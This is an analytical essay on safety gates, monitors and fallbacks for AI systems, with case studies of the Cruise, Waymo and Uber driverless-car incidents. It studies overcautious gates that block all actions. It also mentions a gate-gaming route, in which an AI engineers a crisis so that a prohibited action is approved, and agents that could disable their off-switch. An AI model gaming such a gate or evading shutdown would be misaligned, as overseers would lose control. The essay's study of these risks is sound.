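A gate like this can block a safe action for several reasons. The verifier may miss a proof, or prove only a loose upper limit on the risk, such as 3 per cent for an action whose real risk is 0.1 per cent. The world model is also meant to overestimate an action's possible effects where feasible, which can make a safe action look dangerous. People are too complex to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If that set includes people who never make room, a household robot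 checked this way could freeze like the robot in the corridor.

Errors in the world model also accumulate over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running the AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Monitors would also disable the AI if observations stopped matching the world model.

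Shutting down isn't always safe, as the proposal's example of a self-driving car in motion shows. The proposal therefore calls for a guaranteed safe system to have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The car's backup would meet fewer safety requirements and rely on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This is sensible, but the backup takes over in conditions too unusual for the main system to handle, so it may need a stronger guarantee than the main system does.

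### A fallback that works from the current state

Control engineers have long used a design of this kind, called the *Simplex architecture*. It combines a simple controller that engineers trust with a complex one that performs better but is hard to verify. A decision module chooses between them at every step. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this design to combine learned controllers with traditional ones.

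The trusted controller must be able to keep the system safe from wherever it takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the trusted controller can start there and keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 m per second, and its fallback is to brake at 1 m per second squared. It needs 2 m to stop. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can cover another 0.2 m between checks, so the module has to switch to the brakes when the wall is 2.2 m away.

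The module in a Simplex system checks whether each action breaks a limit and whether the trusted controller will still work as a fallback afterwards. It allows only actions that lead to a recoverable state. If the system starts in a recoverable state and its assumptions hold, the trusted controller is always a safe option, so the system can't reach a point where every option fails.

The main difficulty is knowing which states are recoverable. On a wet floor, the robot might brake at only 0.5 m per second squared, and if it started braking 2.2 m from the wall, it would hit the wall at 1.3 m per second. A designer who always assumes a wet floor has to switch at 4.2 m, which makes the robot overcautious on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowing which states are recoverable as the general constraint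 on safe switching, and notes that some designs combine several fallbacks to reduce the conservatism. For the unstable plant, every recoverable state has a deviation below 0.5, whatever controller is used.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the trusted controller and the decision module to execute correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one can make the plant unsafe.

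The fallback can be an active manoeuvre instead of a stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by taking over and performing a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The survey also reports a disagreement about verification. One school of thought requires extensive proof for the backup controller and the switching logic, while another requires no assumptions about the backup. Some designs check sequences of commands as the system runs, and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

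Engineers can calculate a braking robot's recoverable states from its speed and distance, but nobody can do this for an AI that manages a national economy. The Simplex guarantee therefore doesn't automatically extend to a general-purpose safety gate.

### Rejecting an action because of one plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a gate, which they call a guardrail, for cases where nobody knows the correct world model. They compare it to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, and one of whom is right. If the member who predicts the most harm still considers an action safe enough, so does the member who is right.

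Like the agent that defers to a mentor, which Cohen also helped design, the guardrail builds its uncertainty set from the most probable theories. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. It then rejects an action if

maximum over the theories kept of P(harm | theory, action) > C

where C is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Suppose α is smaller than δ times the initial belief in the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the guardrail then never underestimates the real probability of harm. The guarantee again comes from keeping the true theory in the set.

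A simpler version multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. This is eventually safe if the data are independent samples from a fixed source, but that condition rarely holds because an agent's actions usually change the data it receives.

### How often the guardrail blocks everything

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit that can explode. Each of its ten arms has a random set of up to ten features, and a hidden rule determines which features are valuable. An arm's average payout is the number of valuable features it has, and each pull adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent gets up to 25 pulls, but if a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends.

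The limit is the expected average payout of the best arm, about 4.1, so the most rewarding arms are the most dangerous. An arm with an average payout of 2 explodes on 1.7 per cent of pulls, one with an average of 3 on 13 per cent, and one with an average of 4 on 45 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes. The guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and the bandit often exploded. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, even when C was fairly high, so there were few explosions but little reward. A guardrail that averaged over the theories prevented all explosions when C was small, but allowed many when C was larger. Even a guardrail that knew the true rule allowed frequent explosions with C at 0.1, since a 10 per cent risk on every pull would give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion within 25 pulls.

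If the guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode ends. The set-up is simple enough that one can calculate how often this happens before the first pull.

| Guardrail | All arms rejected, C = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Knows the true rule | 3% of episodes |
| Averages over all rules | 1% |
| Uses the worst possible rule | 57% |

There are 1,024 possible rules, all equally probable at the start. A 95 per cent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and any α below about 0.001 keeps every rule. Under the worst rule, all ten features are valuable, so the guardrail accepts only arms with at most two features. No arm has so few in 57 per cent of episodes, or in 90 per cent when C is 0.01. The agent earns nothing in these episodes and never gets the data that would eliminate the worst rules.

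Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Their experiment makes blocking everything look safer than it may be in practice, because the only loss from ending an episode is the reward the agent might have earned.

### When nobody tests waiting

Suppose an AI runs the cooling system at a chemical store. The main pump is failing, and the AI proposes switching to a backup. A safety gate rejects any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak under any plausible theory. Switching is dangerous only during the changeover, but waiting carries a 2 per cent chance of a leak every hour until a repair crew arrives in eight hours.

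| Theory about the backup pump | Belief | Switch now | Wait one hour | Wait eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is sound | 70% | 0.2% | 2% | 15% |
| It is worn | 25% | 0.5% | 2% | 15% |
| Its seal is cracked | 5% | 3% | 2% | 15% |

The gate blocks the switch because of the 3 per cent in the last row. If it doesn't count waiting as an action, it never tests waiting, and the store faces a 15 per cent chance of a leak (1 − 0.98⁸). Switching has only a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a leak, averaged over the three theories, so blocking it makes a leak about 36 times as likely.

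Waiting also fails when tested against the same theories, since even one hour of it exceeds the limit. If the gate then chose the option with the lower worst case over the next hour, it would choose waiting, at 2 per cent, over switching, at 3 per cent. It would make the same choice every hour until the crew arrived. To avoid this, the gate has to compare both options over the full eight hours, which gives a worst case of 3 per cent for switching and 15 per cent for waiting.

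Waiting for an hour and then switching has a worst-case risk of 4.9 per cent, so delay alone doesn't help. But if the crew could arrive within an hour, waiting would have a total risk of 2 per cent. A worst-case planner would then wait, while one that averaged over the theories would still switch.

### When every option fails

Once the gate tests waiting too, it can't approve any option. One solution is to rank the options by their worst-case harm and choose the lowest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for an AI guardrail, similarly suggests that the guardrail can point to the safest option when a policy might be harmful under some interpretations. In the chemical store, that means switching pumps.

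If some theory predicts that a leak is certain whatever the AI does, ranking actions by worst-case harm produces a tie, as in the delivery robot's universal flood. Minimising regret would still favour switching, because switching is at least as good as waiting under every theory, and waiting can raise the risk by as much as 14.7 percentage points.

The system could also call an engineer, but a ten-minute call adds about 0.3 per cent to the risk of a leak. Finding out whether the seal is cracked wouldn't justify this delay, because switching is better either way. The call is worthwhile only if the engineer might suggest a safer third option.

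*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also warns that estimates become unreliable when a question assumes something that is almost certainly false. It suggests rejecting such questions, especially if harm could result. This is a reasonable defence against trick questions, but the same rule could block every response to a real emergency if the model had assigned that emergency a probability near zero.

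If a gate relaxes its limit when every option fails, an AI could get a prohibited action approved by first creating a situation in which doing nothing is worse. The gate therefore has to reject any action that would leave no safe option, as a Simplex decision module does. Rejecting such actions wouldn't help if the pump failed through no fault of the AI, so the store also needs a fallback that engineers have tested in advance.

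### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Another approach is to limit how much an action raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that does this. An AI trained only to make honest predictions estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it abstains. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, the system withholds the answer, which can trigger a safe fallback.

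The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A limit of ln 2, for example, allows an action that at most doubles the odds of harm. In the chemical store, the odds of a leak from switching are at worst 1.5 times the odds from waiting one hour, and about a sixth of the odds from waiting eight hours, so the gate would allow switching in both cases.

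However, this test becomes more permissive as doing nothing becomes more dangerous. If the alternative is waiting eight hours, a limit of ln 2 would allow an action with a 26 per cent chance of causing a leak. A system that always abstained would add no harm by this measure, even if abstaining were disastrous. Bengio and colleagues say that risky abstention needs separate analysis and that agents need a conservative default action.

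Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The probability of this is at most the share of such predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If the share is one in a billion and training raises it at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

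### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers who study how to stop AI agents from causing side effects have found that the choice of *baseline*, the situation against which they measure an agent's effects, can change its behaviour in surprising ways. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would be from the baseline:

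average over states s of max { R(baseline, s) − R(current state, s), 0 }

where R measures how easily the agent can reach s, on a scale from 0 to 1.

One study compared three baselines in *gridworlds*, small simulated environments made of squares. Using the starting state as the baseline gave the agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by other people. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a diner, and the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

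Using the state that would have resulted without any action by the agent solved this problem but created another. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. After collecting the reward, it put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without its help. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both mistakes by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

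Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, also use a step-by-step baseline. Their agent has its main goal and several auxiliary ones, which can be random. Apart from a scaling factor, the penalty for action a in state s is

λ × average over auxiliary goals i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

where Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still achieve goal i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent avoided the side effects in five gridworlds, including one in which it could disable its own off-switch. When the researchers changed the baseline, the agent again interfered with a moving belt or undid its own rescue.

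Doing nothing has a penalty of zero by construction, so if λ is large enough, the agent prefers it to any action that changes what the agent can achieve. Suppose the delivery robot's depot is about to flood, and waiting one more step would destroy the robot. Leaving would preserve abilities that the robot would otherwise lose, but the formula penalises gains as well as losses, so leaving incurs a heavy penalty.

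The measure from Krakovna and colleagues counts only losses, so the robot could leave without a penalty. But it could also smash every parcel on its way out, since the flood would have destroyed them anyway. Both measures work better when doing nothing is reasonably safe.

### Tasks with a safe stop

Defenders of safety gates can reply that many tasks do have a safe way to stop, including several of the applications suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues. If an AI can't prove that its translation of a program into another language is correct, the owner can keep using the original. A laboratory can refuse to make a suspicious DNA sequence. An AI that only writes mathematical proofs for a checking program can simply fail to find one. In such cases, the main harm from overconservatism is usually delay, which is reasonable to accept in return for a strong guarantee.

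Even here, keeping the original program may be risky because it could have security flaws that attackers can exploit. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to replace old software with verified versions. Other applications they suggest have no obvious safe way to stop. For example, if an AI that designs climate interventions can't prove that any of them is safe, the planet keeps warming.

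Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. The programme has since moved towards software, where a failed proof is easier to tolerate.

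In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said the programme had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because he expected many of the AI capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, says in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

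According to the *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. Existing first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA has since announced £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

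ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to problems with overcautious gates. But the new focus leaves gates largely untested in the harder case, where a system must keep running while a verifier searches for a proof. Software developers can usually wait for the proof, but an electricity grid must keep supply and demand in balance during the search.

Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems such as energy and transport. The plan describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together, so the proof would have to cover what happens after the main controller loses control. One example it gives of a safety specification limits harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". For a power grid, engineers would first have to decide whether doing nothing means holding every generator at its current output, handing control to human operators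 or disconnecting customers.

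## Driverless cars whose safe stop was not safe

For a driverless car, doing nothing usually means stopping, which is also the standard fallback when the car can't continue. Two incidents in San Francisco show how stopping can cause harm. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In December 2025, a power cut led many cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, to stop at dark traffic lights and wait for human help.

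In normal driving, these cars act on predictions of what other people will probably do, so they aren't pure worst-case planners. The Cruise car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian spent crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A worst-case planner would have allowed for her stopping. The cars are cautious mostly when they are unsure or can't go on.

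### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sorts automated driving into levels, defines the *minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At levels 4 and 5, where no human driver has to be ready to take over, the car must be able to reach this condition by itself.

The standard lets the car do this by stopping in its current lane, leaving the traffic lanes before it stops, or driving back to its depot. Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be minimal. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has spent four years pushing for a "floor", a minimum that a stop must meet to qualify. In his view, a car that pauses in a busy lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as level 3, the level that still relies on a person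 as backup.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a driver on board. It defines a "minimum risk manoeuvre" rather than a condition. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop where it can reduce risk the most at the time, or otherwise in its own lane. It may not drive off again until a person operates it. A robotaxi in a city has nobody on board to do that, so its software or remote staff must decide when it moves.

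### Cruise: a pull-over based on a wrong belief

Cruise commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate the crash of 2 October 2023. The safety engineer Philip Koopman combined their reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). A pedestrian was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her path, and she stopped in the lane beside the Cruise car. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there.

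| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
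| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph and came to rest with a wheel on her leg. She survived with severe injuries. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because her body was making a wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. After the collision, the software never recognised that someone was underneath the car.

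According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have avoided the collision entirely if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane. It stopped within two seconds of hitting her, but stayed still for only a twentieth of a second. It then moved again to reach a minimal risk condition, or safe stop, outside the traffic lane. According to a recall notice published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a "lateral collision". Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was.

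Pulling over is sensible after a side impact that leaves the road ahead clear, because a stationary car can cause further crashes. If a person is under the car, pulling over is one of the worst things it can do. The software used pulling over as its fallback without allowing for that possibility. The fallback also relied on the same perception that had just failed, so it offered no independent protection.

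Even without worst-case planning, the car could have done better by comparing expected harms. Suppose that dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a minute while remote staff check the video. Pulling over at once is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. The car had just braked hard for an object that its software treated as a possible person, so the real chance was far higher. A side camera also showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

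A remote assistance team in Arizona connected to the Cruise robotaxi within five seconds of the impact and could see that it had hit someone, but the car was already pulling over. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited for remote confirmation before moving. He also thinks the designers may have been reacting to public criticism of earlier robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic. His reconstruction depends on reports that Cruise paid for and partly redacted, and he advises readers to assume that they present the company as favorably as possible.

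Cruise recalled 950 cars to update how they behave after a collision. Fortune (2023) reported Cruise's estimate that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles, as Waymo's had by the end of 2025, could have about one to ten such crashes. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company hadn't told officials about the dragging.

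### Waymo: waiting for an answer in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, an account of the blackout, says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in the cars' requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed replies. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively".

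Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, in a filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park the cars or return them to its depots.

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo staff or others had to retrieve it in the rest. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals, since it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. Some cars also stopped more than once, so SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly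 describes the total as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

### Blocked ambulances and busy telephone lines

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers doesn't remove cars already blocking a junction, and cars returning to a depot may still have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

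The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars interfered with its work:

- At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 p.m., a Waymo car blocked a street and held up a fire engine or other unit on its way to a building fire. A dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold at 5:53.

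The first case happened hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog doesn't explain it. In the other two, emergency crews needed help from a company that was already struggling to answer requests from its own cars. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold, on an evening when emergency calls were about 40 per cent above average. Stopped Waymo cars also blocked seven public transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

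The city warns that it can't use its records to fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also believes the records undercount the incidents, because staff were busy with the emergency. The delayed ambulance is still clear evidence of unsafe inaction, although the filing doesn't include the patient's outcome.

### When every car has the same doubt

A single car that waits half a minute at a junction does little harm, and other drivers can often go round it. But in a blackout, the same uncertainty affects hundreds of cars at once. A simple queue model shows how quickly this can overwhelm the people meant to help. The model's figures are invented because Waymo hasn't disclosed its own.

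Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote workers, each of whom takes half a minute to answer a request. Together, the workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 80 minutes of driving, which produces about 10 requests a minute. Almost every car gets an answer immediately.

Once there are more requests than the workers can handle, they answer 40 cars every minute without a break. Each of the 800 cars therefore gets an answer once every 20 minutes on average. If it drives for T minutes between requests, it spends the rest of those 20 minutes waiting:

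average wait = (number of cars / answers per minute) − T

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Average wait, including the answer | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 10 | 0.5 minutes | 5 |
| 40 minutes | 20 | 0.5 minutes | 10 |
| 16 minutes | 50 | 4 minutes | 160 |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 15 minutes | 600 |

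Doubling the normal number of requests has no visible effect on waiting times. At five times the normal number, a fifth of the fleet is standing still, and at eight times, half of it is. This may be why Waymo's checks worked in smaller outages and seemed to work for most of the afternoon. Waiting times barely change until the staff reach their limit, so a company that watches only waiting times gets little warning.

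The queue also forms fast. If requests suddenly rise to eight times the normal number, about 250 cars are waiting ten minutes later. Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after its surge began. The queue has a limit, because a stopped car sends no new requests.

Anyone who assumed that the cars' uncertainties were independent would have judged the staffing more than sufficient. Under that assumption, if an average of five cars are waiting on a normal day, the chance that more than 20 are waiting at any given moment is below one in ten million. But averages from normal days reveal little about a day when all the cars face the same problem. The same error arises in the 20-step task when ice makes every step bad on the same day.

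Hiring enough people for the surge would be expensive. Handling 80 requests a minute would take at least 40 workers, who would be busy only an eighth of the time on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper. If the company could cut requests by three-quarters by sending the cars information about the blackout, the original 20 workers could easily handle the rest. But the cars would then make most of the decisions without human help, which is safe only if they can handle junctions where the traffic lights are out.

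The example is optimistic because it assumes that every answer gets a car moving. Smith noticed from pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If a worker clears a car to proceed while another stopped car is in front of it, the cleared car still can't move and may have to send another request. If a quarter of the answers are wasted, the ten-minute wait in the table becomes nearly 17 minutes. Smith suspects that the industry manages these queues poorly, and that treating each car as independent makes such jams hard to clear. Staff might do better to answer the car at the front of a jam first, even if its request came last.

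Koopman's advice to Cruise, to wait for a person before moving, resembles the rule that failed at Waymo, but it suits crashes with pedestrians well. These are rare and seldom happen to many cars at once, so a remote worker will nearly always be free. Moving could also do much more harm after such a crash than at a dark traffic light. Dark lights are a routine problem, and a single power cut can make a whole fleet request help at once.

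### Waymo's reply and its critics

Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that called for new rules. It called the event a novel challenge, noted that the city had advised residents to stay at home, and said its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully. It had also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way for staff to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

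Both changes address the mechanism in the queueing example, and they should help in the next power cut. City officials object that power cuts, earthquakes and communication failures are foreseeable, and that companies should plan for them. They want the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, joint exercises with emergency services, and data on where and for how long cars stop. The case for scaling plans with fleet size is strong. In the example, 20 workers could serve a fleet of 400 cars without a serious backlog at eight times the normal rate of requests per car, because total demand would only just reach their capacity. The ten-minute wait arises when the same 20 workers must serve 800 cars at that rate.

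Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman making a similar point about fleet size: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had per car, or when it would have more capacity. Without the ratio of workers to cars, outsiders can't tell how large a surge the company could now handle.

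Waymo also defends itself with its safety record, and its data show far fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers have. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that contrasted these data with disrupted emergency responses. A city could reasonably accept some blocked streets in return for fewer injuries. But crash statistics don't include a patient who waits an extra 40 minutes for an ambulance, so they aren't enough to judge whether the cars stop safely.

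The fixes for blackouts don't cover every event that can disrupt a whole fleet. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Nobody reported any injuries. The mayor took the matter up with the state (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars stopped at flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Refusing to drive into floodwater is usually right, but the cars need somewhere to wait that doesn't block the road.

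Smith raises a harder case, in which a disaster also takes down the wireless network. Cars that depend on remote confirmation would then get no answers, however many people the company employed.

International rules are only beginning to deal with where a car stops. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems more broadly than Regulation 157. UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and to monitor them after deployment. The drafters also replaced "minimal risk" wording with the more modest "mitigated risk condition". Two months before the vote, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the reporting requirements, pointed out that under the draft, manufacturers had to report a car that failed to reach this condition when necessary, but not one that reached it by stopping in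 an unsafe place.

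## How lost usefulness pushes builders to be less cautious

Passengers and the drivers behind them notice at once when a driverless car stops for no good reason, but usually nobody can tell when the same caution prevents a crash. A company that makes its cars more cautious therefore hears about the needless stops every day and rarely sees the benefit. This tempts it to shrink the uncertainty set even when no new evidence has ruled anything out.

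Suppose a cautious setting adds two minutes to every five-mile trip and halves the rate of serious crashes, from one every 10 million miles to one every 20 million. After a million miles, passengers have lost about 6,700 hours. The company has a 95 per cent chance of having had no serious crash with the setting and a 90 per cent chance without it, so its record will probably look the same either way. Even after 100 million miles, when the average would be five crashes with the setting and ten without it, there is a 7 per cent chance of five or fewer without it.

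A smaller set of models also looks better by the planner's own figures. The delivery robot's best guaranteed payoff was 0 with three models, 4 with two and 10 with one. Deleting models raises the guarantee without changing the roads, so a manager who looked only at the guarantee would think the robot had improved.

Builders often have good reason to delete a model, because data can show that it is wrong. Deleting a model because planning for it makes the agent less useful is a problem. Designers of offline agents do a mild form of this when they tune penalties to improve benchmark scores, and commercial competition can produce a stronger form.

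### A game between two firms

The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the pressure. Each firm decides whether to keep its planner cautious or make it less cautious. The figures leave out any loss from a serious accident.

| | Firm B stays cautious | Firm B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays cautious** | 5 each | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **Firm A loosens** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | 4 each |

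If B stays cautious, A earns 8 by loosening and 5 by staying cautious. If B loosens, A earns 4 by loosening and 2 by staying cautious. A earns more by loosening in both cases, and so does B. Both firms therefore loosen without having learned anything about the risk, and each earns 4 instead of the 5 it would have earned if both had stayed cautious.

The result can change if the firms face the same choice every year. Suppose each stays cautious until the other loosens, and then loosens permanently. A firm that loosens first earns 8 in the first year and 4 a year afterwards, compared with 5 a year if both stay cautious. Staying cautious pays if the firm values next year's profit at least 75 per cent as much as this year's. If its rival takes two years to notice, the figure rises to 87 per cent. Caution is therefore least likely to last in firms that need results soon and in industries where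 outsiders can't see how cautious a product is.

### Uber: a one-second delay before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It never identified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assumed that she might want to cross, because she was away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted that only from an unbroken record of her movement.

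Uber had good reason to allow for people crossing there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions, and it trained operators to expect them.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency that called for harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, a feature called *action suppression*. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her during it. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the design didn't permit hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car began to slow gently, sounded an alert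 and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay was only part of the reason the crash was so severe, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. With the limit on build-up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, even if it had started braking immediately.

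Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because its own radar might interfere with Volvo's, and about five months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are normal, but it found that Uber's design and staffing decisions had removed several layers of protection and left too much to one person.

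Uber resumed testing in December 2018. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, updated the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and gradually eliminated action suppression. It made most of these changes within months, so technical difficulty doesn't fully explain why it had gone without these protections before.

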